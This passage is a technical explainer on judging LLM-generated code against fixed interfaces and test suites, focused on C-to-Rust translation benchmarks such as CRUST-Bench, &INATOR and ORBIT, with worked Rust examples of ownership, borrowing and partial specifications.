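# Checking LLM-written code against human-written interfaces and test suites

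## What an interface and a test suite say about a program

A common way to judge code written by a language model is to choose an interface and a test suite before the model starts. The interface lists the data types and function signatures that the code must provide, without the function bodies. A signature gives a function's name, the types of its arguments and the type of its result. The test suite is a set of short programs that call those functions on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The model writes the function bodies, a compiler builds the code, and the tests run. Researchers have developed this method in most detail for translating C, an old language used for operating systems and embedded devices, into Rust, a newer language whose compiler rules out many memory errors.

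Take a function that receives two lists of integers and returns the distinct values found in both, in ascending order. In Rust its signature is:

```rust
pub fn common(a: &[i32], b: &[i32]) -> Vec<i32>
```

Here `i32` is a 32-bit integer, `&[i32]` gives the function read access to a list that belongs to some other part of the program, and `Vec<i32>` is a new list for the caller to keep. Three tests go with it:

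```rust
assert!(common(&[4, 3, 2, 8], &[]).is_empty());
assert_eq!(common(&[5, 3, 2, 8], &[3, 2]), [2, 3]);
assert_eq!(common(&[4, 3, 2, 8], &[3, 2, 4]), [2, 3, 4]);
```

This body is correct. It keeps the members of `a` that also occur in `b`, sorts them, and removes repeats:

```rust
let mut out: Vec<i32> =
    a.iter().copied().filter(|x| b.contains(x)).collect();
out.sort();
out.dedup();
out
```

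Delete the line `out.dedup();` and the function is wrong, because `common(&[1, 1, 2], &[1])` now gives `[1, 1]`. All three tests still pass, since none of them has a repeated value in its input. The next body gives the right answer every time:

```rust
let mut out: Vec<i32> = Vec::new();
let mut i: usize = 0;
while i < a.len() {
    let mut found: bool = false;
    let mut j: usize = 0;
    while j < b.len() {
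        if a[i] == b[j] { found = true; }
        j = j + 1;
    }
    let mut k: usize = 0;
    while k < out.len() && out[k] < a[i] { k = k + 1; }
    if found && (k == out.len() || out[k] != a[i]) {
        out.insert(k, a[i]);
    }
    i = i + 1;
}
out
```

Few experienced Rust programmers would write it, though. It uses Rust's syntax but is written like C, with hand-kept counters where Rust offers iterators and a built-in sort. The code is not idiomatic, meaning that it ignores the conventions and abstractions that the language's regular users rely on, but it gets the same test results as the tidy version.

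The function and the test inputs come from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports a real failure on the Python original. ChatGPT's code sorted the common values and then converted the list to a set, which does not preserve the order. The code passed HumanEval's tests, and the fault appeared only when Liu and colleagues added more inputs, such as `[6, 8, 1]` for both lists.

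### Why the two parts go together

Every test line above calls `common` with two lists and expects a list back. If a model writes an equally good function but names it `intersection` or has it return a set, the test file will not compile and the correct code fails. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of changes to real repositories, describes this as a common source of false rejects, meaning correct code that the checks fail. It addresses the problem by stating the class and function names that the tests expect. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a language model reads the new tests and lists the functions they call, with their inputs and outputs. It leaves out internal helpers, which seems right because those should be up to the implementer.

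Types without tests settle very little. Here is an actual interface entry from CRUST-Bench, the C-to-Rust benchmark described below, as the dataset for *Generative Compilation* reproduces it:

```rust
pub fn createRandomFloat(min: f32, max: f32) -> f32 {
    unimplemented!()
}
```

The body is a stub that lets the signature compile before anyone has written the function. The argument names suggest a random number between `min` and `max`, but the compiler checks only that the function takes two floating-point numbers and returns one. A body that always returns zero satisfies the signature. If a test checks that the result is within the range, a body that always returns `min` still passes. That body would harm the surrounding project, a genetic algorithm that depends on random variation.

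Tests can also use a program's command line as the interface instead of its function signatures. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to rebuild the program in any language and with any internal design. The tests run only the finished executable and compare its output, exit codes and files with the original's. This design freedom means that no test can call a single function inside the program, and nobody can require particular types. These are serious limitations for someone who wants a Rust library that other Rust code can use comfortably.

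### The Rust that an interface relies on

C programs access much of their data through pointers, which are memory addresses. C does not stop a program from following a pointer into memory it has already released, or from reading past the end of an array. Both are undefined behaviour, meaning the C standard sets no result for them, so the compiled program may crash, print nonsense or appear to work. A C version of `common` would probably return a bare pointer, and a caller could not learn from its type how long the list is or who has to release the memory.

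Rust uses ownership to decide when to free memory. *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the official Rust handbook, gives three rules: each value has an owner, it can have only one owner at a time, and the program drops it when its owner goes out of scope. If `s1` holds a string, `let s2 = s1;` moves the string to `s2`, and the compiler rejects any later use of `s1`. If both variables owned the string, they would both try to free the same memory when they went out of scope, which can corrupt memory and create a security hole.

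Code that needs a value only temporarily borrows it through a reference. A shared reference, written `&T` for a value of type `T`, ordinarily permits only reading, while a mutable reference, `&mut T`, permits changes. The borrow checker, a part of the compiler, enforces two rules, which Google's *Borrow Checking* explains for learners. A reference cannot outlive the value it borrows, and at any time a value may have either any number of shared references or exactly one mutable reference. The second rule prevents a loop from reading the elements of a list while another line appends to it. The append may move the list elsewhere in memory, and the loop would then read freed memory. The borrow checker rejects such code, which a C compiler would accept.

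Some tasks need operations that the compiler cannot check for safety, and Rust allows these in code that the programmer marks `unsafe`. The official Rust guide to unsafe code lists them: following a raw pointer, calling an unsafe function (including any C function), accessing a mutable global variable, and a couple of rarer ones. Undefined behaviour is still forbidden in this code, but the programmer must prevent it instead of the compiler. Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* warns that a single instance affects the entire program, including the parts in safe Rust.

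"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. By the same guide's definition, safe code can still leak memory, overflow an integer or delete the production database. The version of `common` that keeps duplicates is also safe Rust.

### The acceptance rule

Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRUST-Bench*, paired 100 C projects with hand-written Rust interfaces and with Rust tests that they adapted from the C ones. A task starts from a C repository, treated as a collection of source files $\mathbf{S} = \{S_1, \dots, S_n\}$. The model must produce a Rust repository $\mathbf{R} = \{R_1, \dots, R_n\}$ in which each file translates its C counterpart. The interface is

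$$I = ((s_1, \dots, s_n), (f_1, \dots, f_m)),$$

where the $s$'s are datatypes and the $f$'s are functions. (The letter $n$ now counts datatypes, which need not match the number of files.) The tests are $\mathbf{T} = (t_1, \dots, t_k)$, and each $t_i$ maps the repository to pass or fail. A translation succeeds if:

1. $\mathbf{R}$ conforms to $I$, meaning that it implements every required function with the appropriate types and ownership;
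2. $\mathbf{R}$ builds, so that it gets past both the type checker and the borrow checker;
3. $t_i(\mathbf{R}) = \text{pass}$ for all $i$.

For `common`, a version that returns a set does not conform to the interface, a version that uses a list after moving it does not build, and a version that always returns an empty list fails two of the three tests. The average CRUST-Bench interface has about 31 functions, and one failed test is enough to reject the whole project.

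Conformance matters more in translation than the toy example suggests. One task is a B-tree map, a structure for looking up values by key. Its C function `find_value` walks the tree through raw pointers, but the Rust interface replaces pointers with structured types such as `Vec<u8>`, a list of bytes. A model therefore has to work out what each pointer was for, rather than copy the C line by line and change the syntax.

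However, none of the three conditions bans `unsafe` inside a function body. Khatry and colleagues put that ban in their instructions to the model, and they note that breaking it doesn't necessarily make the build fail. Models rarely broke it in their experiments, but a function with a safe signature can still contain `unsafe` code, so anyone who reuses the rule for its safety benefits should add a check for the keyword.

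### A partial specification

Together, $I$ and $\mathbf{T}$ form a partial specification, which constrains the program without fixing what it does on every input. The set of programs that the rule accepts for `common` contains the tidy version, the one that reads like C and the one that keeps duplicates. It also contains a program that stores the three expected answers in a table and returns an empty list for every other input.

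Each new test can shrink the set of programs that pass. A test that requires `common(&[1, 1, 2], &[1])` to return `[1]` rules out the version that keeps duplicates, but the table program can pass it with one more row. No suite that anyone could run would rule out every wrong program, because even two lists of one element each allow $2^{64}$ different inputs. Yang and colleagues, whose suites have a median of 770 tests per program, concede that any finite suite "necessarily under-approximates" the full specification.

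*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) orders specifications from partial to complete. Tests are at the partial end, followed by contracts, which are conditions that a program checks whenever it runs, and then by logical statements that a verifier proves for all possible inputs. Specialised languages are at the far end, where the specification is complete enough to generate the code. The paper also distinguishes two faults: a specification is unsound if it rejects valid implementations, and incomplete if it accepts incorrect ones. In an acceptance rule, unsoundness causes false rejects and incompleteness causes false accepts. The three tests for `common` are sound but badly incomplete.

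A more formal specification can have the same fault. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a logical specification for nearly the same function, requiring that the result contain only values found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it for any input, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the common values.

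Calling an accepted program wrong requires a standard outside $I$ and $\mathbf{T}$. For `common`, that standard was an English sentence, and if it had lacked the word "distinct", keeping duplicates would have been a fair reading. In translation, the standard is the original program. CRUST-Bench's instructions, for example, ask for Rust that is observationally equivalent to the C. The original program is a much more reliable standard than prose, though undefined behaviour makes it somewhat less so. Suppose the C program reads past the end of an array and prints whatever it finds there. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) requires the Rust to print the same output, provided that the compiled C program gives that output every time, so a translation that fixes the bug and changes the output counts as incorrect. This convention is workable for scoring, but a team moving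 to Rust to get rid of such bugs may well want the opposite and would have to write its tests accordingly.

### From single functions to translated repositories

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly scored generated code by its textual resemblance to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs can do the same thing as the reference, and they found that wrong programs often scored higher on resemblance than right ones. They ran unit tests instead, as earlier work on code translation had done, and gave each problem a signature, a short description and an average of 7.7 tests. *DevEval* (2024) kept the signature and the tests but drew its 1,874 functions from 117 real repositories, so the new code had to work with existing code. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the task to whole libraries, which a model writes from a description of the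 library's functions, running the tests as it goes. Benchmarks for translation into Rust adopted this approach later. Khatry and colleagues compared six earlier C-to-Rust collections and found that none supplied Rust interfaces or Rust tests. CRUST-Bench supplied both in 2025. Work since then has varied the interface. TRACTOR tests translated libraries through C calling conventions, so that the Rust can replace the old library without changes to the programs that use it. *ORBIT* (2026) reports translations of 24 CRUST-Bench programs both with the expert-written interfaces and with interfaces that its own system generated.

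## Writing an interface that can be implemented and leads to idiomatic code

If the types in an interface for translated code are too restrictive, no safe function body can reproduce the C program's behaviour, and every model fails the task. If they are too permissive, a working body exists, but the types lead to slow and awkward Rust. Most of the difficulty comes from pointers. A C pointer's type doesn't specify who owns the data, how many values it points to or, often, whether the function will change them. A Rust signature has to specify all of this before anyone writes the body.

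### The CRUST-Bench procedure

Khatry and colleagues selected C projects that allocate memory dynamically and already have tests. Four annotators, all authors of the paper, then worked through the projects by hand:

1. Convert the project's own C types, such as structs and enums, into Rust types that avoid unsafe code.
2. Write the function signatures, deciding for arguments and results whether the function owns a value or borrows it.
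3. Give each function the stub `unimplemented!()` as its body, so that the compiler can check the interface on its own.
4. Adapt the C tests into Rust tests that call these signatures.
5. Compile everything to confirm that the signatures and the test calls fit together.

The paper's first author then reviewed all 100 projects, and the annotators implemented 20 of them as a trial.

The second step takes the most judgement. A C version of the earlier function `common` might have this declaration:

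```c
int *common(const int *a, size_t a_len,
            const int *b, size_t b_len, size_t *out_len);
```

The Rust signature, `fn common(a: &[i32], b: &[i32]) -> Vec<i32>`, has two parameters instead of five. The slices and the returned `Vec` carry their own lengths, and the return type makes the caller the owner of the result.

The work took about an hour and a half per project, or roughly 150 hours in all if one person handled each project. It produced 3,085 functions in 299 files. 56% of the functions take references as arguments and 30% involve mutable references, so a model that ignores borrowing will fail on many of them. Half return a type that the project defines.

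The C projects have 34.6 functions on average, only a few more than their interfaces. The interfaces therefore seem to fix most of a project's internal structure, including functions that no outside user would call. This helps keep files consistent, since Khatry and colleagues note that models otherwise tend to write files whose interfaces don't match each other. But it also prevents a model from dividing up the work in a better way. *SWE-rebench V2* does the opposite and leaves out internal helpers. A large public surface is also poor Rust style, and the grading rubric in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* counts making every item public as a fault. However, tests outside a Rust library can call only its public functions.

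Mistakes in an interface carry over into the translations. *Generative Compilation*, for example, instructs its models to fill in the stubs and forbids them to change the signatures.

### What can replace a C pointer

A C parameter of type `T*` has at least six plausible replacements in Rust:

| Rust type | Ownership and access | C pointer that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| `&T` | Borrows one value, ordinarily to read it | The function only reads through the pointer |
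| `&mut T` | Borrows one value and may change it | The function writes a result through the pointer |
| `&[T]` | Borrows a run of values along with its length | The caller passes an array and a separate length |
| `Vec<T>` | Owns a list that can grow | The program allocates an array and enlarges it later |
| `Box<T>` | Owns one value on the heap | One part of the program allocates the object and later frees it |
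| `Rc<RefCell<T>>` | Shares ownership and allows changes | Several parts of the program keep the object and change it |

The last type combines `Rc` and `RefCell`. `Rc` counts a value's owners and frees the value when the last one disappears. `RefCell` checks the borrowing rules at run time instead of compile time, so code can change a value through a shared reference, which Rust programmers call interior mutability. If two uses conflict, the program panics, which normally stops it with an error. The type is very flexible, but the counting and checks add overhead, and the compiler no longer catches borrowing mistakes.

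A C pointer may also be null, but a Rust reference can't be, so an interface wraps the type in `Option` where the value may be absent.

### Correct and precise types

Chen, Coughlin and Bond (2026), in *&INATOR*, set out two criteria for choosing among these types. An interface is correct if a safe Rust program can implement it and preserve the C program's behaviour. It is precise if it is the least costly of the correct interfaces under some cost function. Write $P$ for the C program and $\mathcal{R}(I)$ for the set of safe Rust programs that implement an interface $I$. Then

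$$I \text{ is correct} \iff \text{some } R \in \mathcal{R}(I) \text{ behaves like } P,$$

$$I \text{ is precise} \iff I \text{ has the lowest cost among the correct interfaces.}$$

Correctness alone is easy to achieve, because `Rc<RefCell<T>>` can replace every pointer in a C program. The definition does leave some slack: a body that leaks memory, or that might panic when two borrows collide at run time, still counts. Precision is the harder requirement, as a small linked list from the paper shows. In outline, the C code is:

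```c
struct Node { int data; struct Node *next; };

void push(struct Node *list, int x);          /* insert x after this node */
void replace(int *dst, int x);                /* overwrite *dst with x */
void replace_first(struct Node *list, int x); /* overwrite the next node's data */

/* the main program */
struct Node *list = new();           /* an empty head node */
push(list, 1);                       /* head, 1 */
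struct Node *sublist = list->next;   /* a second route to the node holding 1 */
push(sublist, 2);                    /* head, 1, 2 */
replace_first(list, 3);              /* head, 3, 2 */
replace_first(sublist, 4);           /* head, 3, 4 */
```

&INATOR, the paper's tool, chooses types that amount to this interface:

```rust
struct Node {
    data: i32,
    next: Option<Rc<RefCell<Node>>>,
}
fn push(list: &mut Node, x: i32);
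fn replace(dst: &mut i32, x: i32);
fn replace_first(list: &Node, x: i32);
```

`replace` overwrites the number that `dst` points to, and `&mut i32` is the type that allows this with the least overhead. `&i32` would not allow the write. A plain `i32` would give the function its own copy and leave the caller's number unchanged. `Rc<RefCell<i32>>` would work, but every caller would have to keep its number in a reference-counted container that checks borrows at run time.

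The `next` field has to own the node it points to. `push` creates a node and attaches it to the list. If `next` were a reference, `push` would still own the new node, and Rust would free it when `push` returned. The list would then refer to freed memory, so the borrow checker rejects this version.

`replace_first` has to accept `&Node` rather than `&mut Node`, even though it changes the list. In the main program, `sublist` refers to a node inside `list` and is used again on the last line. Until then, the borrow checker allows other shared references to `list` but no mutable one. `replace_first` can change a number through a shared reference only if the node has interior mutability, which is why `next` contains a `RefCell`.

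The last line of the main program therefore determines the type of a field in the struct. Without that line, `replace_first` could take `&mut Node`, and `next` could be a simple `Option<Box<Node>>`. An author who looks at one function at a time would miss this, so Chen, Coughlin and Bond analyse the whole program. For a library, they also need client programs or tests that use it.

A person could also get the simpler interface without changing what the program does, by looking up the second node again just before the last call instead of holding on to `sublist`. &INATOR can't do this because it takes the C program's pattern of overlapping pointers as given, which the paper lists as a limitation.

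### What "least costly" means

&INATOR measures cost with four numbers, in strict order of priority:

$$(N_{\text{cell}},\ C_{\text{convert}},\ C_{\text{run}},\ N_{\text{array}}).$$

It compares two interfaces on the first number and moves to the next only to break a tie. $N_{\text{cell}}$ counts the pointer types that use interior mutability. $C_{\text{convert}}$ favours types that fit easily with the rest of the program. For instance, a function that takes `&T` also works for a caller with a `Box`, an `Rc` or a mutable reference, because a shared reference can be borrowed from any of them. $C_{\text{run}}$ measures run-time overhead, which is highest for `Rc`, followed by `Box`, a plain value, `&mut` and `&`. $N_{\text{array}}$ counts array types.

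This order is reasonable, but others are possible. In the linked list, `Box<RefCell<Node>>` would also work, since each node has only one owner, and it would have less run-time overhead. The tool probably uses `Rc` because the order ranks ease of conversion above run-time performance.

Precise types also aren't always idiomatic. A Rust programmer who sees `replace_first(list: &Node, x: i32)` would normally expect the function not to change the list. The TRACTOR rubric treats `RefCell` as a fault when it is the first choice for sharing data, and it gives its top mark for ownership to code that restructures the data to fit the problem. For example, a programmer might keep all of a tree's nodes in one `Vec` and refer to them by index. &INATOR would never propose that, because it maps each C struct and function to exactly one in Rust.

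### Flaws in the hand-written interfaces

Chen, Coughlin and Bond compared their tool's output with CRUST-Bench's interfaces for five programs. The two sets were largely the same.

CRUST-Bench's interface for `leftpad`, which pads a string to a fixed length, omits the C version's `dest_sz` parameter. The name suggests the size of the destination buffer, which a growable Rust string needs less. But if the C function's behaviour depends on `dest_sz`, no Rust test can check that behaviour.

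In `rbtree`, a balanced search tree, CRUST-Bench uses `Rc<RefCell<Node>>` for every parameter that was a node pointer in C. This is correct but imprecise. If the node's fields have interior mutability instead, each of these parameters can be `&Node` or `Rc<Node>`. I would not call this clearly more readable, since a shared reference is then little indication of whether a function changes the node.

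The same interface uses `Option` for an absent child, where the C code uses a special `nil` node. This departs from the C structure, but it is what most Rust programmers would do.

The C and Rust versions of `amp`, a library for encoding messages, differ in what they copy. In C, `decode_arg` returns a copy of a string in the message, which the caller can keep after the message is gone. CRUST-Bench's version returns `&str`, a reference into the message, which is valid only while the message exists. In `decode`, the C code stores a pointer to the caller's buffer, whereas the Rust struct owns its string and must copy the text, so later changes to the buffer affect only the C message. Both functions can still be implemented correctly, and a test that only compares decoded strings wouldn't detect these differences.

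CRUST-Bench's interfaces follow ordinary style better than &INATOR's. They use `str` for text and `bool` for truth values, where &INATOR chose arrays of bytes and 8-bit integers. &INATOR works from a low-level form of the program that lacks some of these distinctions.

*ORBIT* reports that some of the supposedly safe interfaces contain mutable global variables, which Rust declares with `static mut`. Using one normally requires the unsafe code that CRUST-Bench's instructions forbid. One example is `libm17`, a radio-protocol library. In *ORBIT*'s run of CRUST-Bench's own repair procedure on this library, the result had 49 unsafe lines, about 4% of the code. ORBIT's translation from the same interface had none, so the globals did not make safe code impossible. The paper doesn't explain whether the agent worked around them or replaced them.

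These findings come from small samples, and the five programs in the &INATOR comparison include the four smallest in CRUST-Bench. They suggest that a competent author with a reviewer will usually produce an interface that someone can implement. It is less certain that the interface will be precise, because a trial implementation can expose an impossible signature but will still succeed if the interface uses `Rc<RefCell<Node>>` everywhere.

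### Experts, solvers and models

A constraint solver can replace much of the expert's reasoning about ownership. &INATOR turns Rust's typing and borrowing rules into logical constraints on the C program's pointers, and the solver Z3 finds types that satisfy them and minimize an objective function. Chen, Coughlin and Bond tested the interfaces by writing safe Rust implementations by hand for the linked list and five CRUST-Bench programs. All six interfaces worked, and the researchers could not find a more precise alternative to any of them. For `amp`, they had written their own interface before looking at the tool's, and the tool's was better because it borrowed an array that theirs passed by value.

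The main drawbacks are time and coverage. Solving took about 18 minutes for `rbtree`, which has 346 lines of C, and about seven hours for a program of 3,656 lines. The tool doesn't support function pointers, unions or pointers cast to several types, all of which are common in C. Some of the larger programs first selected for timing had to be replaced, and others had to be edited. The tool also leaves some decisions open, including where to use `Option`.

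A language model has no such restrictions on its input, but it offers no guarantee either. Tymcrat, an earlier system by Jaemin Hong and Sukyoung Ryu, asks a model for several candidate signatures per function. According to *ENCRUST* (2026), it also shows the model the signatures of already translated functions that the new one calls, and uses compiler errors to fix the types. Chen, Coughlin and Bond report that Tymcrat's interfaces are still often incorrect, and that its later translation step treats them as hints. That works for a translator, which can revise a bad signature as it goes, but not for a benchmark, where the signature has to stay fixed.

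When ORBIT generates its own interface, it follows nearly the same steps as CRUST-Bench's annotators. A coding agent creates the Rust project, translates the types, writes signatures with `unimplemented!()` bodies, and then tries to remove raw pointers and other unsafe constructs. The system compiles the project after each stage and returns any errors to the agent. On 24 CRUST-Bench programs, ORBIT passed the tests for 22 with the expert interfaces and for 22 with its own. It failed on `libpgn` and `impcheck` with the expert interfaces, and on `LTRE` and `tisp` with the generated ones.

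*ORBIT* concludes that generated interfaces are a viable substitute for expert ones. The equal scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the two modes were scored on different tests. In the generated mode, the agent also translates the C test suite into Rust as part of building the interface, because CRUST-Bench's tests call functions by names that a generated interface may lack. For example, the expert interface for `LTRE`, a regular-expression library, turns the C function `nfa_get_size` into a method called `Nfa::len`. The generated interface keeps the C name, so a test that calls `Nfa::len` won't compile against it. If the agent misread a C function when it wrote the interface, it could easily repeat the mistake in the test.

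The two modes also used different models. In the generated mode, GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the interfaces and the cheaper Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote the function bodies. With expert interfaces, Qwen did all the translation. The generated mode therefore had help from a second model, which ORBIT describes as more capable. A fairer comparison would use the same models in both modes and test both translations through something they share, such as the program's command line.

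The `LTRE` example also shows a difference that a pass rate doesn't measure. `Nfa::len` follows Rust's naming conventions, while `nfa_get_size` is a C name in a Rust file. We can't tell from one example how common this is, but an expert makes this sort of improvement without being asked.

Having some interface does seem to help. ORBIT tested this by removing the interface for three programs. On `LTRE`, the agent completed 82.2% of the functions without the interface, 93.3% with the interface but no list matching C functions to Rust ones, and 100% with both. On the other two programs, it completed every function in all three settings. The parts of `LTRE` depend on each other most closely, so a fixed set of signatures probably matters most there.

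### Interfaces that C programs can call

Everything so far assumes that the interface is free to depart from C. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, which funds research on translating C into Rust, uses both kinds of task. A translated executable only has to reproduce the original's input and output, so a translator may change any signature. A translated library must keep the original's function names and signatures. For `common`, that means something like this:

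```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn common(
    a: *const i32, a_len: usize,
    b: *const i32, b_len: usize,
    out_len: *mut usize,
) -> *mut i32
```

The function again takes five parameters and has to rely on each length being correct. It is also unclear again who frees the result. If existing C callers pass it to C's `free`, the Rust code must allocate it with C's `malloc`, because memory from Rust's allocator may be incompatible. The signature also requires some unsafe code at the boundary.

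In return, the C callers can stay as they are, and a team can replace one library at a time. Testing is also simpler, since the same test program can call the C and Rust versions and compare them. With an idiomatic interface, somebody has to adapt the tests and either rewrite the callers or write an adapter for them.

It is hard to tell how much the C signatures hurt correctness. On a set of TRACTOR's hardest tasks, ORBIT passed four of five executables and five of eight libraries. The ORBIT paper attributes the difference to the stricter library requirements, but one of the library failures came from using a single-precision power function where C computes in double precision, which could happen behind any interface. The closest to a matched pair is a task on integer underflow that appears in both forms. ORBIT passed the executable and failed every test of the library, but two of the programme's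 six research teams succeeded on each form.

A translator can also provide both an idiomatic Rust interface and a C interface. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a system that first writes a safe Rust translation, which Rust users can call directly, and then adds separate wrappers for C callers. Each module of the safe part begins with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe block in it.

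This arrangement needs tests of both the C interface and the safe Rust code behind it. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* describes a translation with a safe internal function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it. Instead, the wrapper contained a complete second implementation and never called the safe one. Tests that go through the C interface would exercise only the unsafe copy, so the safe, idiomatic function could be wrong without affecting the score. A few Rust tests that call the safe function directly would check it.

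Some projects do the reverse and put an idiomatic Rust interface over C code that they haven't translated yet. *Crustify* (2026) sets a useful standard for these interfaces: users should never have to write unsafe code, handle raw pointers or free a C object by hand. The compiler can't confirm that such an interface is safe, because it doesn't check the C code underneath. A signature without pointers is therefore good evidence of safety only when the function body is also safe Rust. *Crustify* cites a study by McCormack and colleagues that found 46 cases of undefined or unwanted behaviour in 37 Rust libraries that call foreign functions.

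## What the compiler can check before and after the code is written

An author can compile an interface before giving it to a model, which catches a wrong name or type within seconds. Compiling the model's finished code is a much stricter test, because the compiler then has function bodies to check. A good deal of code that compiles still gives wrong answers.

### Why a stub compiles

As a stub, the function `common` looks like this:

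```rust
pub fn common(a: &[i32], b: &[i32]) -> Vec<i32> {
    unimplemented!()
}
```

The signature declares a list as the return type, but the body never produces one. According to Rust's *Macro unimplemented*, the body is shorthand for a panic with the message "not implemented", so any call to the function stops the program. An expression that never finishes has the type `!`, called "never", which the compiler accepts where the code needs some other type. This does no harm because, as Rust's *Primitive Type never* explains, no value of type `!` can exist, so the program never carries out the conversion to the other type.

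An exception is a stub for a function that returns `impl Iterator<Item = f32>`, which means some unnamed type that yields floating-point numbers one at a time. The compiler infers the type `!` from the stub's body and reports that `!` is not an iterator. The author can avoid this error by converting the stub to a concrete iterator type.

With the stubs in place, the compiler checks that every type in the signatures exists and that every call in the tests matches its signature. A test that calls `common` with three lists, or compares its result with a string, won't compile. These checks find mistakes in the interface and the tests before they can be attributed to the model. Running the tests against the stubs is also useful, because nearly all of them should panic. Any test that passes at this stage either never calls the interface or expects a panic.

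The compiler also checks lifetimes, which are labels for how long a reference stays valid. It rejects this signature, whatever the body:

```rust
fn longer(x: &str, y: &str) -> &str {
    unimplemented!()
}
```

The result has to point into some existing text, and the compiler must be able to stop the caller from using it after that text is gone. Under the rules in Rust's *Error code E0106*, a programmer can leave out the result's lifetime if the arguments contain only one lifetime, or if the function is a method that borrows its own object. Here the result could come from `x` or `y`, so the programmer has to write the lifetime. The signature `fn longer<'a>(x: &'a str, y: &'a str) -> &'a str` lets the caller use the result only while both strings exist.

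The author can still choose the wrong lifetime annotations. If only `x` and the result carry `'a`, the stub compiles, but the compiler rejects a body that returns `y` when `y` is longer.

### A signature that compiles but has no useful body

The following interface also compiles:

```rust
struct Node { value: i32 }
struct List { nodes: Vec<Node> }

fn first_mut(list: &List) -> &mut Node {
    unimplemented!()
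}
```

This mistake is easy to make in translation. A C function that finds a node may take a read-only pointer to the list, because it changes nothing itself, and return a writable pointer so the caller can edit the node. C's standard function `strchr`, which finds a character in a string, follows this pattern. Translating each type separately gives the signature above.

The obvious function body, `&mut list.nodes[0]`, fails because Rust does not allow a mutable borrow through a shared reference. If it did, two callers could share the list and each get a mutable reference to the same node. Putting the nodes in a `RefCell` doesn't help, because it gives write access through a temporary guard that the function would drop on returning. A programmer could leak a copy of the node and return a mutable reference to the copy. This compiles, but the caller's edits change only the copy. The usual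 fix is to take `&mut List`, or to return the node's index and let the caller edit the node.

Clippy, the standard Rust linter (a program that flags suspect code without running it), has a check for this pattern, but it misses ordinary stubs. According to the check's source code, it warns only if the function has no body, is marked `unsafe` or contains an unsafe block, presumably because the borrow checker already covers safe bodies. The stub has a body, so Clippy doesn't warn, and the body borrows nothing, so the borrow checker doesn't reject it. Clippy does warn about such a signature inside a trait (a list of functions that a type must provide), as Rust's tests for the check show. An author could therefore copy the signatures into a temporary trait without bodies and run Clippy on it. That would catch `first_mut`, but not the wrong lifetime on `longer`.

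An interface that type-checks is well formed, but it may still be impossible to implement. Type-checking is also a much weaker test than correctness as Chen and colleagues define it, because a program that panics at every call matches the signatures but doesn't behave like the C original.

Even when the function bodies are real, the compiler can miss a mistake in an interface. If the earlier function `replace` took a plain `i32` parameter, its body would be complete and safe but would leave the caller's value unchanged, and somebody would have to run the code to notice.

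### The trial implementations

Khatry and colleagues therefore implemented 20 of the 100 CRUST-Bench projects themselves. The 20 included short and long single-file projects, projects whose files depend on each other, and at least one project from each application area. All 20 implementations passed all their tests.

This check was sensible but small. If 12 of the 100 interfaces had been impossible to implement, a random sample of 20 projects would have missed all 12 about 6% of the time. The 20 projects weren't chosen at random, but their spread probably made the check more likely to find a problem.

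Later work provides better evidence about the other 80. Before choosing hard projects for its experiments, *Generative Compilation* ran GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark. The models could solve around 80 of the 100 projects without compiler feedback, and each solution is also a trial implementation of the interface. The remaining 20 had reference solutions. So every interface in CRUST-Bench probably allows a program that passes the tests. This is weaker than correctness in the &INATOR sense, because tests can't cover behaviour that the interface leaves out, as `leftpad` does by omitting the `dest_sz` parameter.

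### Type check, then borrow check

Once a model has filled in the function bodies, the compiler checks each function's types and then its borrows. It generally skips the borrow check for a function with type errors, so fixing a type error can reveal an existing borrow error.

This function, shortened from an example in *Generative Compilation*, has no type errors. It is meant to strip a fixed-size header from a message and report whether the header marked it as urgent:

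```rust
fn summary(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..HEADER];
    msg.drain(..HEADER);
    let urgent = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
    format!("{urgent}: {msg}")
}
```

`tag` is a reference to the start of the message, not a copy. The call to `drain` removes the header and shifts the rest of the text forward, but the next line still uses `tag`. A C version would compile, then test the wrong characters when run. The Rust compiler rejects the function because `drain` needs a mutable borrow while a shared one is still in use. Adding `.to_string()` to the `tag` line fixes the error by making a copy.

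Rust does not turn every C mistake into a compiler error. Some become panics at run time, and others remain:

| Mistake | What happens in safe Rust |
|---|---|
| Using or freeing memory after its release | The compiler rejects it |
| Changing a list while holding a reference into it | The compiler rejects it |
| Two threads changing the same data without coordination | The compiler rejects it |
| Forgetting that a value may be absent | The compiler demands that the code handle the case, but the code may choose to panic |
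| Reading past the end of an array | The program panics |
| Conflicting borrows of a `RefCell` | The program panics |
| Integer overflow | The program panics in a debug build and normally wraps round in a release build |
| Objects that own each other in a cycle through `Rc` | The program leaks memory |
| Returning the wrong answer | Nothing |

Panics are usually preferable to undefined behaviour, but they still leave the user without an answer. Overflow is especially easy to mistranslate from C to Rust, because C defines unsigned arithmetic to wrap round. A hash function that relies on this will panic under Rust's default test settings if the model translates it with a plain `+`, but may work in the release build. The compiler catches only overflows it can work out in advance, such as adding 1 to the constant 255 in an 8-bit integer.

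The guarantees in the table also depend on the unsafe code inside any library the program calls (Momeu and Sen, 2026, *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*). *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) lists lifetime checks that are missing from the compiler itself, which allows memory bugs. The Rust developers had fixed only some of these gaps. Most of them involve unusual combinations of language features, so a translated C program probably won't run into them by accident.

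### The compiler errors that models made in 2025

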